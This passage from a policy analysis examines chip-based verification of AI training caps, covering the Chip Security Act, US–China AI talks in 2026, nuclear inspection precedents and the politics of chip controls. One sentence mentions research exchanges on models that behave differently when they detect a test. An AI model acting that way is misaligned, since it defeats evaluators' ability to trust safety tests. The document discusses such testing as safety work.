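China's regulator acted when the Chip Security Act was still only a bill and, if Nvidia's denial was true, the H20 had none of the features the bill's supporters wanted. Chinese officials evidently follow these proposals closely and are willing to use them against American companies. Proposals for one-sided tracking can therefore cost American exporters sales, or at least give Beijing an excuse to discourage buyers, before any tracking feature exists.

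The affair is much weaker evidence of how China would respond to a treaty. Nobody had offered Chinese engineers a device they could take apart, or proposed the same checks for chips in the United States. A government could reject a foreign tracking system and still accept a shared one. A better test would be an offer to put the same jointly designed meter on a few thousand chips in each country, including Huawei's. Such an offer would not threaten Huawei's sales, so a Chinese refusal would be much stronger evidence that China objects to verification itself.

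The affair also complicates an argument that export controls make a future treaty easier. Scher and Thiergart point out that if the controls concentrate AI chips in fewer countries, fewer governments have to take part in monitoring them. But Asia Times (2026) reports a consensus among Chinese commentators that more curbs will only push China's companies towards self-sufficiency. If those companies stop buying American chips, features that Nvidia builds will reach only old stock and smuggled chips in China. Huawei would then have to install any meter, and only the Chinese government could make it do so.

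### What each side would have to be able to check

A monitoring device has to satisfy two governments. The one hosting it worries that it will leak secrets or shut the chips down, while the one relying on its data worries that the host has altered it to send false reports.

American engineers dealt with this problem when they designed seismic stations to monitor a possible ban on nuclear tests, expecting to place some of the stations on Soviet soil. Each station would sign its measurements cryptographically so that the Soviet authorities couldn't change them unnoticed, but would leave them unencrypted so that the authorities could read everything it sent. A device that monitors AI chips could work the same way. The owner of a data centre would see every report before sending it, and could refuse to send one that contained anything beyond the agreed facts.

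British and Norwegian scientists later built a detector together for checking nuclear warheads. It measures the radiation from a closed container but shows the inspector only whether the object passes. The FlexHEG designers want something similar from a processor that reports whether a training run stayed under a cap. The precedent is encouraging but limited, because Britain and Norway are allies and no treaty has depended on the detector.

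Governments could avoid some of the difficulty by putting the device beside the AI chip instead of inside it. Scher and Thiergart suggest a secondary processor for location checks, and Petrie and colleagues would start with a custom network card. Nvidia and Huawei could then keep their chip designs secret, while engineers from both countries examined everything about the much simpler device. If all commands to the chip had to pass through the device, it could also block unexplained ones. That would give a Chinese owner of an American chip some protection against the remote shutdown that the regulator asked about in 2025, but not against a timer hidden inside the chip.

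The countries would also need assurance that the devices had not been tampered with during manufacturing. They could build the devices in a shared factory, or each could build its own and let the other take apart a random sample. Suppose each country has a million monitored chips and each device monitors a server of eight, for a total of 125,000 devices per country. To hide a month-long run of 10^25 operations, a government would need about 10,000 H100-class chips, so it would have to tamper with 1,250 devices, or 1 per cent of its total.

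| Hidden run, completed in 29 days | Chips needed | Devices to doctor | Sample that gives a 95 per cent chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 10,000 | 1,250 (1%) | About 300 |
| 10^26 operations | 100,000 | 12,500 (10%) | About 30 |

These samples are small enough for a laboratory to examine carefully. The calculation assumes that the laboratory would recognise a doctored device and that the host alters no devices after the sampling. Inspectors would therefore have to keep sampling working data centres for as long as the agreement lasted. They would also have to worry about stolen keys, which Scher and Thiergart consider the main security problem for remote location checks.

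The United States and China would need the same rules, but those rules could affect them very differently. If the United States is a year ahead when a pause begins, a strict pause would keep China a year behind. Chinese negotiators would probably want something in return, most obviously relief from export controls. China Daily complained in an editorial on 12 November 2026 that Washington calls for cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China. American negotiators could answer that more chips would make it easier for China to cheat. Good verification would weaken that objection, because the new chips would come with monitors attached.

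The United States would refuse as firmly as China to let the other country control an off-switch alone. It worries about Chinese cranes in its ports, and would hardly let Beijing shut down a data centre in Texas. The easiest way to avoid this problem is to use chips that only report and have no off-switch.

### What nuclear inspectors can and cannot do

Most international inspection already works by reporting. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks governments' records of nuclear material, seals containers, installs cameras and sends inspectors to take samples. It can't disable a facility. If its board finds that a country has broken its obligations, the board reports the country to the United Nations Security Council, whose members decide what to do.

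This limit makes inspection easier to accept. A country that admits the IAEA's inspectors gives away information but keeps control of its power stations. A remotely controlled off-switch on a chip, or an operating licence that needed a foreign signature every week, would go well beyond this. The IAEA is therefore a good precedent for meters, seals and location checks, but not for licences.

North Korea showed that a government can shut out inspectors who have no power to stop it. In December 2002 it removed the IAEA's seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors. The agency reported the breach to the Security Council within two months, but other governments failed to use the warning in the more than three years before North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

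An AI agreement might leave far less time to respond. A government that openly broke a cap with 100,000 H100-class chips could finish a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. That is hardly long enough to negotiate sanctions, so other governments would have to agree on their response before the breach. For the same reason, some safety advocates will still want chips that stop by themselves, even though an agreement to use them is harder to negotiate.

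The IAEA is also a weaker precedent for China and the United States than it appears, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises both as nuclear-weapon states and the agency inspects only the civilian sites they volunteer. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is closer to what a training cap would need. Under it, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors lived beside one in Utah. Both sides had equal obligations, and neither team could stop the other side's production line. China has never had such an arrangement with the United States, although it admits international inspectors to chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

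### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

The two governments talked about AI more in 2026 than in any earlier year, but the public accounts of their talks do not mention verification through chips.

| Meeting in 2026 | Result | Position of chips |
|---|---|---|
| May, Beijing | Plans for a trade board | Apparently outside the board's work |
| 20 September, New York | A first discussion of AI within the trade talks | Export controls off the agenda |
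| 23–25 September, Washington | A regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | Not in the announced results |
| 19 November, Shenzhen | Support for "minimum guardrails" and for human involvement in military decisions | No breakthrough, three days after new American restrictions |

The trade board that China and the US agreed on in May covers "non-sensitive goods". The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* interprets that phrase as leaving advanced semiconductors, AI and export controls "outside the room". Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry then placed the September discussion of AI inside the trade talks. But the US trade representative said that export controls on chips were not on the agenda, according to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a column on a Chinese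 technology site.

Huxiu's column also describes a case that may explain why the governments wanted an incident channel. During the conflict with Iran in the spring, an American military analyst used a chatbot to prepare a report, which wrongly said that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. American forces had begun an operation to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and realised it was baseless. CNN published the story two days before the New York talks. The Pentagon declined to comment, and neither government has linked the incident to the channel. If the account is right, the danger came from careless use of an ordinary model, and a meter on training would not have prevented that.

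The September agreement left much undecided, including what to call its subject. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese version of the announcement says "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). It was also unclear what would count as an incident or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). According to Huxiu, the main disagreement is over who decides whether something is a serious threat to national security. China wants a reciprocal definition and does not want Washington to set the threshold alone. The same demand would arise over who writes the rules for a chip.

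Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, the account that had attacked the H20 a year earlier, lists three Chinese aims for the November talks: common grades of AI risk, rules for reporting incidents, and a larger role for China and other countries in AI governance. It says the reporting rules should set deadlines and specify what happens if one side fails to report. This shows some interest in binding obligations, though the article doesn't explain how either side would discover an incident that the other had concealed.

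The summit produced less than this. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that President Trump said "it's good to have at least minimum guardrails" but added that he and President Xi had not defined them. The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation meant to suppress the technology. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that before the September summit he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. These remarks give at least as much reason to doubt that the current American president would accept governed chips as to doubt that China would.

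Specialists who want the talks to succeed also advise against starting with verification. At a Brookings Institution discussion in October, Kyle Chan suggested "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment favoured technical exchanges that would improve safety without binding either side, for example on testing models that behave differently when they detect a test. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, was asked whether arms control was a suitable framework at this stage and said "The short answer is no." He cited the two countries' different views of the risks and a lack of the data needed for such negotiations, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

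Lewis's second reason is partly circular, since verification is one way to get the data. His first is harder to answer, because a government that doesn't think a large training run is dangerous has no reason to let foreigners count the run's operations, however well they protect its secrets.

### Chinese views on verification

Chinese officials have said much more about American backdoors than about what they would accept instead. In September 2024, however, two Chinese scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, joined Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others in a statement from Venice that called for research into ways to verify safety claims made by developers and possibly by states. The statement listed security features on AI chips as one possible method, alongside audits and software records. Yao and Zhang are eminent, but they did not speak for the government, and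 supporting research is a much smaller step than allowing a foreign-designed device into a Chinese data centre.

More recent commentary from China deals with cooperation in general. After the May summit, Fudan University (2026) published an assessment that called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. In the Chinese business publication Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Under such rules, each government would eventually want proof that the other's developers had done the tests. Auditors could provide much of that proof without new hardware.

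Even if China signed an agreement, some of its data centres might not comply. Local officials are promoted partly for delivering investment and growth, and a large AI laboratory brings both. During the campaign against air pollution in the 2010s, some local governments under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until the central government sent its own inspectors. A tamper-evident meter might therefore appeal to the central government as a way to check on its provinces, though it would appeal much less if the readings also went to the US government.

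### Countries that import chips

Governments other than those of the United States and China have said very little in public about chips that a foreign government could track or stop, but their conduct gives some idea of what they might accept. In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring a permit and 30 days' notice to export or transship high-performance American AI chips. This helps the United States catch smugglers, but Malaysian officials issue the permits under Malaysian law. A location check that reported directly to the US Bureau of Industry and Security would bypass those officials.

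The Gulf states have accepted conditions on the chips they buy. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved large chip sales to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, on condition that both companies met strict security and reporting requirements. They wanted the chips badly and had no equally good supplier. But their acceptance of reporting duties doesn't show that they would accept chips that the US government could switch off remotely.

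The closest comparison to a kill switch in AI chips is the F-35, an American fighter that many allies fly. In March 2025, after the Trump administration cut off some military help to Ukraine, European politicians asked whether Washington could disable the aircraft remotely. The office that runs the programme replied that there was no kill switch, but critics pointed out that owners depend on American software and spare parts anyway. Portugal's defence minister questioned whether to buy the aircraft, while Belgium, which saw no good alternative, still planned to order more.

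Countries that buy AI chips have a Chinese alternative, though not yet an equal one. China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Asia Times. Huawei can't supply many of them while it struggles to meet demand at home, and Bessent thinks China's chip industry is "probably many years behind". For now, an honest buyer would probably put up with a location check to get a faster chip. It would have more reason to refuse an operating licence, because a trade dispute could then disrupt its hospitals and banks. If Huawei catches up, buyers will be able to refuse both the check and the licence.

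Chinese chips could carry controls too, and a buyer in Jakarta would find it no easier to check Huawei's products for a backdoor than Nvidia's. Importing countries would therefore benefit from the open designs and factory inspections that the United States and China would need in order to trust each other. They would benefit most if the treaty let their own engineers take part, because even a country without a signing key could then check whether anyone had built a switch into the chips it bought.

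## Who supports chip controls, and under which argument

Foreign governments will judge American chip controls partly by what American politicians say the controls are for. Members of Congress usually say they are for staying ahead of China. Supporters of the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to check that nobody has diverted their exported AI chips, disagree about most other questions in AI policy, but nearly all of them defend the act on national security grounds.

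Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, and Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, both back the Chip Security Act, though they would probably oppose each other on a bill to slow American developers. On 3 December 2026 the committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at a hearing called "Protecting America's AI Advantage". *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) reproduces the opening statements. Scott spoke of preserving America's "sovereignty and dominance for generations to come". Warren said "We need to rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence" and promised to fight for that in the next Congress. She then said that, whatever people thought of AI regulation, she had not met a single American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States.

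### Nineteen months in Congress

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Act on 8 May 2025. A week later four Republicans and four Democrats introduced a House version, which Reuters covered in *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House bill's lead sponsor, Bill Huizenga, said the United States had to stop people from evading export controls to keep its technological advantage.

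The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges. The vote was almost certainly 42–0, because a public bill tracker gives the official action as approval "by the Yeas and Nays: 42 - 0", wording Congress uses for recorded votes. Bloomberg Law instead reported a voice vote, in which members call out their answers and nobody counts them. Committees sometimes take a voice vote first and a recorded vote later the same day, which may explain the difference.

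In July supporters of the Chip Security Act found a faster way to pass it, through the annual defence bill. According to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, the Senate manager's amendment would include the act and two related bills. A manager's amendment is a package of changes that a bill's leaders have already agreed on. The other two bills were the AI Overwatch Act, on chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act, which presses allies to restrict sales of chip-making equipment. The White House had not taken a public position on any of the three. Senate Democrats had just voted against starting debate on the defence bill because of its cost and the war with Iran rather than the chip bills.

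Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so attaching the Act to it would save the sponsors from having to find time for a separate vote. But negotiators can drop a measure at the last moment. Faisal recounts that in 2025 Nvidia lobbied, with White House support, to remove the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips. Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that the two companies were again asking the White House to remove or soften the chip provisions this September.

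Nvidia's position weakened in November. Huang resigned over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, whom American officials reportedly suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 12 November that there was growing consensus on limiting chip exports to China, according to CNA's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Huang has since returned to his job. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal* reports that he testified that he never had any sign of such links and did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips.

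Shortly before the hearing, Scott gave the last approval that the negotiators needed. As of 5 December the Act is close to becoming law, but both chambers still have to pass the final defence bill and the president has to sign it. The bill also covers weapons and soldiers' pay, so the result won't show how many legislators wanted the Act. The committee's 42–0 vote is a better measure of support.

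### Reasons for supporting the Act

Most of the Act's conservative supporters treat it as part of a contest with China. Dorsey also tried to reassure Heritage's readers, many of whom dislike regulation, that companies could choose how to check their chips and would have to report only suspected diversion, without giving up customers' data. Heritage has also published *AI: Why We Can't Stop (but Must Steer)*, so its support for tracking chips probably would not extend to a pause in training.

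Democrats have been just as willing to make security arguments. Warren, who supports all three chip bills, wants every chip that leaves the country tagged "so we can tell what country it goes to". Ted Lieu of California, one of the original House sponsors, had signed a public statement in 2023 on the risk of human extinction from AI. The coalition therefore included people worried about catastrophe from the start, although the bill's sponsors presented it as a measure against smuggling.

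Some supporters would also make money from the Act. Start-ups such as Lucid Computing sell software that verifies where chips are, and a legal requirement would bring them customers. Congress should treat their technical claims as cautiously as Nvidia's, although their financial interest doesn't make those claims wrong.

Rehman, who has no legal training, is unusual in judging the Act mainly by how it could support a pause. No senator has publicly argued for the Act on that basis.

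### A safety group's appeal to American dominance

The Center for AI Safety organised the statement that Lieu signed, which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed it. In 2024 the center's CAIS Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and be able to shut those models down. The governor vetoed the bill.

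The CAIS Action Fund's two explainers on the Chip Security Act cite Chinese missiles, the tracking of Uyghurs, American chips in Russian weapons and the size of the American lead. In one, the fund says that with location checks, "American AI stays dominant globally because countries buy U.S. chips", and that every chip sold to an adversary leaves one fewer for American companies. Neither explainer mentions extinction or AI systems escaping human control, although a banner on the fund's website advertises a proposal "to prevent catastrophic escalation".

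These positions are compatible. Someone who fears extinction can also want to keep chips from the Chinese military, and an explainer written for Republican offices will discuss what those offices care about. In the explainer, "dominance" mostly means selling the most chips. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center, opposes an American bid for a different kind of dominance, through superintelligence.

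Even so, the explainers omit that the Center's director thinks his country could cause a disaster by trying to win outright, and that he has called for operating licences and region locks. The fund sums up the bill by saying it "verifies where chips are, not what they compute", although a cap on training would depend on what they compute.

The supporters agree about smuggling but would probably disagree about a limit on American developers. The last column of the table is inferred from their arguments and other public positions.

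| Supporter | Main argument for the Act | Likely view of a cap on American training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tim Scott | The United States must win the race with China | Against |
| Elizabeth Warren | The Chinese military should not get American AI | Open to it |
| Dorsey, for Heritage | The country with the best chips will lead in AI | Against |
| Location-checking start-ups | Their technology works and exporters need it | Depends on whether the cap creates customers |
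| CAIS Action Fund | Smuggling helps China's military and shrinks the American lead | For, if it applies the reasoning behind SB 1047 |
| Rehman | Tracking could help to verify a pause | For |

### The chip industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Two other trade groups, the Information Technology Industry Council and the Software & Information Industry Association, worried that the rules would make American companies less competitive. In a joint letter, technology and chip associations said that location checks should be "validated at a global deployment scale" before the government required them.

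The CAIS Action Fund replied that nobody could validate a system worldwide without first deploying it worldwide. This is a good answer to the letter's wording, though the government could still begin with a trial in a few countries. The complaint about feasibility was also weaker by March than a year earlier, because the bill had come to accept audits and signed statements, so a company that couldn't make location signals work had other ways to comply.

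The association's doubts conflict with Representative Bill Foster's account. He told MIT Technology Review on 12 November, in an interview relayed by Newsroom America, that Nvidia had told him in private that of course it could do the tracking. He added that he hadn't asked why the company wasn't already using such tools voluntarily. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

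Foster has an interest in showing that his bill is practical, and nobody has produced a document to support his account. But his account fits what Nvidia has done. The company privately demonstrated location software in 2025, and the CAIS Action Fund quotes it as calling software-based verification "technically feasible to develop". The trade association may also have been speaking for members with less capable chips, but its largest AI chip company is unlikely to have thought it couldn't develop the checks.

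Nvidia can no longer plausibly argue that tracking is impossible, because it now requires some customers to accept it. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes Huang as telling the committee that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China and that Fleet Intelligence would help "detect and prevent" this. The remaining disagreement is about who sets the rules. Nvidia decides which customers must run Fleet Intelligence and could change its mind, whereas under the Act the Commerce Department would decide what counts as an adequate check.

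Nvidia spends heavily on lobbying, but much of that money has gone to causes other than fighting the Chip Security Act. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* describes a campaign for permission to sell more chips to China, led by the company's general counsel, Tim Teter. At the hearing, Senator Banks accused the company of spending $5 million to fight his own bill. Neither figure measures Nvidia's spending against the Chip Security Act, which would not block any of its legal sales.

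Rehman assumes that pressure from industry, mainly the Semiconductor Industry Association, lengthened the Act's deadlines. The main deadline had already grown from 180 days to a year by August 2025, so the association's statement in March 2026 can't have caused that change. Earlier lobbying might have, or Congress may have decided that 180 days was too short to write and test new firmware.

Some opponents share the goal of the bill's sponsors. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt (2026) urged Congress to leave such additions out of the defence bill. He wanted to protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry. A legislator who cares only about American leadership could therefore be persuaded to vote either way.

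### Money for treaty research

Researchers working on the features that a treaty would need have donors but very little political support. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which commissioned the fullest account of FlexHEG, launched its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 with £59 million. David Dalrymple, who originated FlexHEG, ran the programme. Most of the money was for mathematical methods to guarantee how AI systems behave, so FlexHEG can have received only a small part of it. Even the whole sum would be about 15 per cent of the $500 million that CSIS estimates as the minimum cost of designing a leading AI chip.

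The other notable donor is Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of the money he donates, held a grant round for FlexHEG in 2024. Grants like these can pay for designs and prototypes, but a manufacturer would have to commit its own engineers to put a protected meter into millions of chips. No law or large customer has given manufacturers a reason to do that.

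No legislature appears to have considered a bill that would require FlexHEG. Congress came closest when the Chip Security Act included a study of workload verification, which drafters later removed. The removal did not visibly reduce support for the bill in committee, where nobody voted against it.

Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year. It would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate, and a system would verify the licence before a chip could connect. This resembles the boot control he tied to export licences, which Reuters reported in May 2025. The new bill would be awkward for the CAIS Action Fund, which promised that chips would have no kill switch.

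### What safety groups gain and what they give up

Safety groups have a good practical reason to argue for chip controls on security grounds. Congress has never capped a training run, but a committee approved the Chip Security Act with no votes against it. Judging by Warren's speech, security arguments seem to work because people who disagree about regulating AI can still vote to stop smuggling.

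It is less clear that safety arguments would have failed. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers, largely on safety grounds. Those laws mostly require disclosure and audits, so they are much milder than a cap, but the Chip Security Act is mild too. Nobody has asked Congress to vote on the same bill based on a safety argument. The Super Micro charges and the Nvidia scandal also helped the Act advance, and both would have worried legislators whatever argument the lobbyists used.

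The main risk for safety groups is that they can't control what the coalition does next. The Trump administration has argued for selling chips to China to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Someone who supported the Act for the sake of American dominance could accept that argument and weaken the controls. The same person would have no reason to support a limit on American developers, and might oppose one because it would help China catch up.

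Safety groups could also lose credibility abroad. Chow reported that Beijing denounced the three chip bills in July as a threat to global supply chains. Chinese officials had already used American statements about tracking against Nvidia in the H20 affair. If the CAIS Action Fund later told Chinese officials that a shared meter was for everyone's safety, they could quote its promise that location checks would keep American AI dominant.

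The bargain still looks reasonable for this bill. The Act is narrow, the fund's factual claims about smuggling are mostly sound, and location checks would do little harm to a future treaty. The fund could reduce the risks by saying openly that it also wants limits on American developers. It might lose some Republican allies by doing so, but Warren called for both such limits and tougher chip controls in a speech on the day Scott cleared the Act for the defence bill.
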